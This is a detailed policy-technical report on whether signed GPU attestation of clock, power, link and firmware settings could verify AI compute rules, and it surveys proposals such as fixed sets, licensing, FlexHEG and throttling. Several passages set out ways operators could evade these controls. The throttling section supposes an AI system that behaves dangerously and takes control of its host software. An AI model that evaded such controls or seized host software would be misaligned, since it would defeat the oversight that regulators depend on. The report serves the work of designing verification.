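Administrators usually change these limits with nvidia-smi or the programming library behind it, which NVIDIA's *Device Commands* describes. The power command accepts any value within the range the GPU allows. The clock command takes a minimum and a maximum frequency.

Neither limit survives a reboot or a driver reload, after which the GPU returns to its defaults, normally full power. On Linux, the driver can unload whenever no program is using the GPU, unless the administrator has turned on persistence mode, which switches off at every reboot. An operator that had promised to cap its chips at 400 W could therefore break the promise by accident between two jobs. A regulator who wanted a lasting cap would do better to ask NVIDIA to put it in signed firmware.

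NVIDIA says that on the H100's generation, a new memory clock takes effect only when the GPU next initializes, which an administrator can trigger by reloading the driver. Initialization would be a convenient time for the firmware to measure the setting, but NVIDIA does not say that it does.

NVIDIA has added a command for its Rubin generation that shifts the relationship between clock and voltage, but only in the direction that slows the chip. A regulator relying on a signed clock ceiling would want NVIDIA to confirm that no management command, on any generation, can raise the clock above that ceiling.

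Several power limits can also apply at once. On modules that combine a GPU with a CPU, the lowest one takes effect. nvidia-smi displays a peak-power multiplier that neither it nor the library can change, so administrators must have another way to set it, perhaps through the management controller. Even a complete and accurate log of nvidia-smi commands might therefore omit some changes.

The tool does show some cumulative records that would be useful to a verifier, such as how many microseconds a power cap, heat or the power supply has held the clock down. The GPU's board also stores a running total that appears to record how long the driver has been loaded. If the GPU signed that total, a verifier could use it as an upper limit on the time in the training-compute formula. At present these figures pass through the kernel driver, which the GPU does not measure.

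### Links, cooling and network cards

Link speed readings can be misleading even without tampering. For PCIe, nvidia-smi reports the current and maximum link speeds. The current speed may drop when the GPU is idle. The maximum also depends on the server, so moving a GPU from an older server to a newer one could raise both numbers without changing the GPU itself.

For NVLink, the tool reports whether the bandwidth is full or degraded. In systems where NVLink connects several servers, the tool also gives an identifier for the group of GPUs that can reach one another. A regulator would learn more from this group than from the speed of one link. However, the identifier is not among the claims NVIDIA lists, and a GPU's entry into the group depends on software the operator runs.

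Cooling and power supply can change a GPU's speed while every setting stays the same. If the chip gets too hot, its hardware cuts the core clock by at least half. The server's power supply can also force the clock down, through a signal called a power brake. A blocked air duct could therefore cause the low clock readings a verifier sees. The fan reading would not necessarily help, because it gives the fan's intended speed, so the reading still looks normal when the fan is jammed. Many data-center GPUs also have no fans of their own.

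Heat and power shortages only slow a chip, so they don't invalidate an upper bound on its performance. But they are a problem for anyone who estimates future training from past output. If an operator's chips had been overheating, better cooling would raise their output without changing the signed reports.

An operator can replace network cards without touching the GPUs. Swapping 400 Gbit/s cards for 800 Gbit/s ones would double the bandwidth between servers but leave every GPU's report unchanged. A verifier who also collected reports from the cards would notice that the cards' identities, and perhaps their model, had changed. Changing the speed of a port on the same card would be harder to detect, because NVIDIA's published list of measurements for these cards does not include port speed.

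### The gap between a report and use

Most attestation checks a machine only once, usually at boot, so it cannot detect later changes. Spina and colleagues propose repeating the checks for as long as the machine runs, with evidence about its running software every 60 seconds by default. But for GPUs, the evidence they list is the model, the firmware and driver versions, and the confidential-computing mode. It does not include clock limits, so more frequent reports would not reveal a change to one.

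Checking so often would also produce a lot of data. Spina and colleagues require a separate report from each GPU and leave scaling to whoever deploys the system. If 100,000 GPUs each reported once a minute, the verifier would receive 144 million reports a day.

Random checks would take less work. Suppose that GPUs did sign their current clock limit, and that an operator exceeded an agreed limit 10% of the time. Thirty checks at random moments would have only a 4% chance of all missing this. If the operator exceeded the limit 1% of the time, the chance would be 74%, but the extra computation would also be small. For example, if the agreed limit were half the full clock, running at full speed 1% of the time would add only about 1% to the total. However, the operator may still see the challenge before it reaches the chip.

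### Locks, reset counters and signed extremes

Other products or standards include several ways to cover the whole period since the last report, but NVIDIA does not appear to offer any of them for a GPU's clock or power limit. All of them depend on the signing key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it through a physical attack could sign a false report.

| Remedy | Existing example | Status on NVIDIA GPUs |
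|---|---|---|
| Lock a setting until reset | Power-limit lock on Intel processors | Some modes change only at a reset, but no public claim reports a locked clock |
| Sign a count of resets | Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in most servers | No such claim |
| Sign the minimum or maximum since boot | Debug-token bits on the ConnectX-8 | Unsigned slowdown counters |
| Flag measurements that change during a check | DMTF's open-source SPDM code | Not documented |
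| Send an event when a measurement changes | SPDM 1.4 standard | Not documented |

The firmware would lock a clock ceiling by setting it at boot, ignoring any later command to raise it, and signing both the value and its locked status. Operators could still run the clock below the ceiling to save energy, because a verifier who wants an upper bound only needs the ceiling to stay fixed.

A lock lasts until the next reset, so the verifier also needs to know whether a reset has happened. A signed counter can answer this if it goes up by one at each reset and never goes down. Suppose that 1,024 H100s each sign a locked ceiling of 1,000 MHz and a reset count, and that 90 days later they sign the same ceiling and the same counts. The ceiling must have been in force throughout. Using the 540,672 16-bit operations that an H100 can do per cycle, the most these chips could have performed is

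1,024 × 540,672 × 10<sup>9</sup> per second × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

With 8-bit numbers, the maximum would be 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, still below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Without the lock, the verifier would have to assume the top clock of 1,980 MHz, and the 8-bit maximum would be 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If these were the operator's only chips, the lock and the counter together would let the verifier rule out a run above the threshold.

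Real chips would often have been reset between checks. NVIDIA's tool recommends a reset after some memory faults, and on recent servers an administrator can reset a single GPU. If a chip's count had gone from 412 to 415, the verifier could conclude only that the ceiling might have been higher for part of the 90 days, not that the operator had cheated. The chip could remove this doubt by storing the ceiling from each boot in permanent memory and signing the whole list at the next check. A Trusted Platform Module's count could not replace the chip's, because it covers only server restarts, and an administrator can reset a GPU without restarting the server.

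Signing the highest value since boot would let operators change the limit at any time, but it would loosen the bound. If an H100 ran at 1,000 MHz for 90 days except for one minute at 1,980 MHz, the signed maximum would be 1,980 MHz, and the bound would almost double. A signed cycle count would avoid this, since that minute would add very little to the total.

A signed minimum would suit rules that require a setting to stay on or above a certain level. For instance, if a regulator required a certain firmware safeguard, the chip could sign the lowest security version it had run since the last check. That record would have to survive resets, because firmware changes at a restart.

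### Change flags and events in SPDM

SPDM includes a flag that lets a device warn that a measurement has changed. On the project page of DMTF's open-source SPDM code, a developer, rw8896 (2024), asked how a device should detect such a change. A contributor replied that the device must keep track of the measurements it has already sent and compare them when the verifier asks for a signature. The flag therefore appears to cover changes during a single exchange, not those in the days or weeks between exchanges.

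Events in SPDM 1.4 can cover longer periods. The verifier, or software acting for it, keeps a session open with the device, and the device sends a message when a measurement changes. DMTF specifies several kinds of message:

- **Measurement changed.** The device lists which measurements have changed, and the recipient can then request the new values.
- **Update pending.** The device warns that a firmware update or configuration change will alter certain measurements. The recipient can inspect the new values in advance and end the session if it objects, but it cannot stop the update.
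- **Events lost.** The device admits that it has failed to deliver some events, and should repeat the message until the recipient acknowledges it.

A warning of a pending update would suit settings whose changes take effect only after a restart. nvidia-smi already shows the current and pending values for MIG mode, memory encryption and error correction. If the GPU signed both values, a verifier could see that a change was pending.

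NVIDIA's network devices do not seem to support events. NVIDIA's guide lists eight SPDM commands for them, and none concerns events or sessions. NVIDIA's *Secure Messages using SPDM*, in a newer version of the guide, describes support for encrypted SPDM messages as available on request, which would provide part of what events need.

An H100 in confidential-computing mode opens an SPDM session with the kernel driver in the customer's virtual machine. Any events sent over that session would go to software that the customer controls, and the customer might be the company under inspection. A regulator would be better served if the GPU kept its own list of changed measurements and signed it in the next report. NVIDIA would also have to add the clock and power limits to what the GPU measures, because SPDM events cover only measurements.

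## Proposals for what chips should attest

Most published proposals would have a chip limit which other chips it can exchange data with, or record how much work it has done. Few would have it sign its clock or power limit.

### The fixed set

Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed the fixed set in January 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they were looking for technical features that could exempt a chip from 3A090 and 4A090, the matching export-control entry for computers. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a manufacturer would assemble chips into pods, within which they could exchange data at full speed, but only slowly with anything outside. The chips would also test for changed firmware or added chips, and stop working if they found either. No chip enforces such a limit today.

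Ansari mentions that a BIS request for comment suggested limiting bandwidth outside the pod to less than 1 GB/s. Suppose the limit allowed each chip 1 GB/s in each direction, and an operator divided 1,024 H100s into 128 pods of eight. To train the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, each chip would have to send about 4 GB out of its pod after every step. That would take about 4 seconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.47 seconds. Even if communication and arithmetic overlapped perfectly, training would be about eight times slower than with fast links.

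The fixed set limits how fast a chip can send data outside its pod, so its value depends on link settings. Under that limit, halving every chip's clock would make no difference, because the arithmetic would still finish long before the data exchange between pods. The chips keep their full arithmetic rate and TPP, so a signed clock ceiling or SM count would give an outsider no information about the limit. To let outsiders check the limit, each chip would have to sign the identities of the other chips in its pod, the highest rate at which it can send data outside the pod over any port, and the version of the firmware that enforces that rate.

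The limit is much weaker against low-communication training. If the pods in this example exchanged data once every 100 steps, they would lose only 8% of their speed, although the model might learn less per step. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an operator who compromised only a few devices could use them to carry combined gradients between pods. Repairs are a problem too, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a fixed set has to allow replacements.

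### How tight a limit would have to be

A regulator would also have to choose the maximum interconnect rate. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested whether a limit could prevent training while still letting an operator serve AI models to users. The experiment measured the traffic between two servers, each with two A100s.

| Job | Traffic between the servers |
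|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training, exchanging every 500 steps | None most of the time, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 0.0007 GB/s |
| Text generation | About 0.00001 GB/s |

One proposal is a limit of 0.001 GB/s (1 MB/s) on data transfer. The DiLoCo run sent about 100 GB in total, which would take 28 hours at that rate. The ordinary run sent more than 10 TB, which would take almost four months.

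Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable", because the monitoring software runs on the operator's machines. The software also took a reading only every 15 seconds, and loading a model onto the servers exceeded the limit. The tests used four GPUs, too few to show how a production cluster would behave, and did not cover reinforcement learning. An operator would have to attest that the software monitored every link between servers and that nobody had altered the readings. A GPU could not attest that every link was monitored, because it cannot detect a network card that it does not use, even one in the same server.

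*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by Lucid Computing, a company that sells verification technology, proposes a similar limit. Network equipment would hold each rack of 72 GPUs to 1 Gbit/s, or about 1.7 MB/s per GPU, and a router would send users' requests to racks at random so that one rack could not pass work to a chosen partner. The company estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's biggest would take at least 350 times as long. An AI system produced that analysis, and nobody has built or attacked the design. The estimate is inversely proportional to the cap, so a limit of 10 Gbit/s would reduce it to 35 times.

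At 1 GB/s per chip, the fixed set's limit would be nearly 600 times looser than Lucid's. A signed statement that a chip belongs to a fixed set would therefore mean very little unless it included the rate.

### Adjustable caps and workload records

O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version of the fixed set, which would cap the number of other chips each chip can communicate with. Chips would check each other's cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and only a regulator or another trusted body could raise the cap. Operators with and without permission for a large training run could then use the same hardware. A verifier would want each chip to sign its current cap and the authorization for it.

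Chips could enforce the cap by encrypting everything they send. The regulator would limit cluster size by controlling who received the keys. The H100 has circuits for encrypting PCIe traffic but would probably need new ones for NVLink. Chips could instead challenge each other at random times to prove their identities, which would be less secure. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a cap can be adjustable after manufacture without being easy to bypass.

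They also propose recording what chips do, to support rules that set a threshold for training compute. The simplest record is a signed count of clock cycles or operations. A more ambitious system would try to distinguish training from other work by its patterns of computation and communication. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only when operators were not trying to fool it. An operator could add pointless computation to disguise a training run or split the run among several data centers.

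The most detailed records would cover a developer's training data or safety tests. The developer would have to run its software in a protected environment that could prove such facts without revealing the data or the model.

### Licenses that run out

Kulp and colleagues also propose offline licensing, which would require a chip to have a license that expires. In their version, according to Ansari, a chip without a valid license falls to 1% of its normal performance. O'Gara and colleagues describe licenses that expire after a set amount of computation. These would also let the regulator calculate the maximum computation a chip could have done, without requesting a report. If each license allowed 10<sup>20</sup> operations and the regulator had issued a chip 1,000 of them, the chip could have done at most 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

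*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding licensing through a firmware update. Existing chips could support this within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. The chip would need to reject older firmware that ignored licenses, so a verifier would want a signed record of the minimum firmware version the chip accepts.

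### FlexHEG

A design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, relies much less on the accelerator's settings. A separate "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against a set of rules. A secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering.

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, even with highly sophisticated physical tampering. Decision-makers should also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

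*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) develops this into an engineering plan, intended partly for international agreements in which no government would give another detailed access to its AI projects. In the more secure design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a guarantee processor, which could be a modified network card. This processor can count operations across many accelerators and block work that breaks the rules. The verifier would not need to trust the clock or power limit that the accelerator reports.

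The verifier would still need some configuration claims, but they would be about the guarantee processor. A signed count of operations is useful only if the verifier knows which firmware produced it, which rules were in force and whether the enclosure was intact.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG parts would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. They also want large-scale deployment by 2027. Even if a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, the replacement would not be complete before the end of 2028, so the 2027 target depends on adding parts to existing machines.

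Added parts are easier for an operator to disconnect, and they may not get the data they need. For example, a guarantee processor in a spare PCIe slot could read the accelerator's memory, but Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode currently blocks such reads. If a regulator required this mode for security, that kind of guarantee processor would not work.

If a developer only has to prove what it has already done, the enclosure needs to show signs of any tampering. If the developer promises not to do something in future, the enclosure must also disable the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rules.

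### Dynamic throttling

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) proposes circuits that would slow a chip on command. No existing rule calls for them. They are meant to slow an AI system that has started to behave dangerously, without shutting down everything else on the chip. Because the AI system might control the host computer's software, the throttle would have no software interface and would respond only to a detector on the chip or a cryptographically signed command from a trusted authority.

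The throttle would mostly restrict the L2 cache, on-chip memory that all the SMs share. Ma and Forzani simulated the throttle's effects on an A100.

- Cutting the cache to one-eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% when a model was reading a prompt, but hardly affected text generation.
- Making the cache take eight times as long to respond reduced performance by 80% when the model was generating text, but hardly affected prompt reading.

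Lowering clock speeds also worked well in the simulations, but it slowed too many other programs. The cache controls would add fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, which is negligible for a GPU. Their effect would stabilize within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Nobody has measured these slowdowns on a real chip, and the simulated programs ran trained models instead of training new ones. Training, like prompt reading, does a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data, so a smaller cache might slow it too. However, an operator who expected the throttle to stay on could rewrite its software to need less cache.

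The throttle leaves the number of SMs, the operations per cycle and the SM clock unchanged, so a chip slowed by 80% would have the same TPP. A speed test also would not prove that the throttle was on, because an operator can easily make a fast chip run slowly. To prove it to an outsider, the chip's root of trust would have to read the throttle's state directly and sign it. A verifier checking a whole month would also need a signed history of that state, as with a clock limit.

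### Ansari's feasibility ratings

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 governance mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development (R&D), and speculative. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, and chose the more cautious one when sources disagreed. The table shows the mechanisms most relevant to signed configuration, with three activity-based ones for comparison.

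| Mechanism | What the chip would sign or enforce | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Identity | Near-term |
| Location checks in software | Identity, in a timed reply | Near-term |
| Attestation and licensing on existing security hardware | Identity, firmware and license | Near-term |
| The same, but secure against a government that has the chip | Identity, firmware and license | Requires R&D |
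| Link limits outside the chip | Nothing | Near-term |
| Link limits inside the chip | Permitted partners and maximum outside rate | Speculative |
| Counting operations on the chip | Total operations | Requires R&D |
| Proving facts about a workload in a protected environment | Workload details | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Records of activity | Requires R&D |

The taxonomy's 20 entries do not include a signed clock ceiling, power limit or partitioning mode, so it does not rate them directly. A cooperative manufacturer could probably add a signed clock ceiling in the near term, because the SPDM standard already allows a chip to sign a plain number.

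Ansari rates protected environments as R&D partly because they lack support for jobs on several GPUs. That reason is partly out of date, because several H100s can work together in confidential-computing mode with recent enough firmware. Extending the protection to a whole training cluster is still unsolved.

The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as counting operations, are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would then take another four years to become widespread.

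### Objections from industry and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements untested and potentially infeasible. That objection is reasonable for counting operations on a chip, since Ansari reports that no working prototype exists. It is much weaker for identity and firmware version, which NVIDIA's chips already sign for paying customers. Lawmakers could require those two first and add anything else only after a successful trial.

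On-chip security features might also benefit the industry. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that export controls must be far-reaching to work, which harms US companies, and proposes on-chip mechanisms as a way to improve on those controls. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that BIS certify chips with strong security features and apply additional export restrictions only to chips without them. Certification would give manufacturers a reason to build these features but would not make the engineering easier.

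China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, and NVIDIA replied that its chips had none. A signed report cannot disable a chip, and the operator can refuse to pass the report on. But whoever controls licenses or throttles could use them to slow or stop another country's computers. Ansari thinks better engineering alone cannot remove the objection to this control, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with governments' consent and cannot shut down their nuclear facilities remotely.

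Petrie and Aarne propose making the guarantee processor's design public, letting outsiders check it, and accepting updates only when enough of the agreed parties approve. This would help with FlexHEG but not with existing GPUs. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so the Chinese government cannot confirm that the code that signs reports does nothing else. It could reasonably accept signed reports from NVIDIA's chips as evidence about American data centers and still keep those chips out of Chinese ones.

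### Secrecy, updates and the owner as adversary

Configuration claims reveal less about a developer's business than workload records do. A chip's model and firmware version are hardly secret, although a complete list of chips would reveal a company's total capacity. Traffic and operation counts could help a competitor work out the size of a model or when its training began. Ansari points out that cloud companies already collect their customers' hardware configurations and chip-hours for billing. Sharing them with a foreign inspector would be a much bigger step. Petrie and Aarne propose that the hardware check compliance automatically, so that model details never reach the inspector. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification will always conflict to some extent.

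Firmware updates make hashes a lot of work to rely on. After every release, the verifier needs new reference values, and someone has to confirm that the new version still enforces the old limits. If an operator updated 100,000 GPUs before the verifier had the new values, all of them would fail the check. No one seems to have published an estimate of how much work the updates would create.

Attesting a plain number, such as a maximum clock of 1,980 MHz, would avoid part of this work because the number can stay the same through many releases. A regulator could also require a minimum security version instead of an exact one, so that operators could install urgent fixes immediately. Someone would still have to test whether new releases reported their limits correctly. FlexHEG could delay urgent fixes if several governments had to approve each one.

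A critic, struct (2024), compares the RAND and CNAS proposals to digital rights management, which tries to stop people copying films and games. The comparison is fair in one respect, since the owner has the device and may want to defeat its controls, as cryptocurrency miners did with NVIDIA's hash-rate limiter. But a pirate needs to break the protection on a film only once, whereas a developer evading a physical control might have to modify thousands of chips. Ansari considers that implausible even for a government, and argues that controls need only make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and leave evidence when governments cheat. A firmware flaw would be much more serious, because one attack could then work on every chip.

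### Activity records or configuration first

The case for activity records is strongest for rules about training. An operator with 16,384 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 18 days. If it used them only to answer customers' questions, it could not prove this with configuration claims, because the chips would have the same identities, firmware and clock ceilings if they were training a model. Configuration claims can clear an operator only if its hardware is too limited to break the rule. Activity records would not affect a chip's export classification, because BIS scores chips on their capabilities.

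Activity records also need supporting configuration claims, even when a device outside the chip makes the records. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a device copying network traffic can miss data that stays at a lower level of the network, so an inspector would need to know how the operator had wired the cluster.

The main argument for starting with what chips already sign is that chips sold today without meters will matter for years, whatever manufacturers add to the next design. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of accelerators remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about adding equipment to data centers. It concludes that some agreements could rely on existing hardware, and that verifying rules on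 AI in data centers could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort to install dedicated verification hardware.

Starting with existing claims would also let regulators learn how to collect reports, handle failed checks and replace broken chips before a treaty depended on them. But officials might mistake a passed check for evidence about training. NVIDIA could make its existing reports more informative, without changing any chips, by publishing what each of the H100's 64 records covers.
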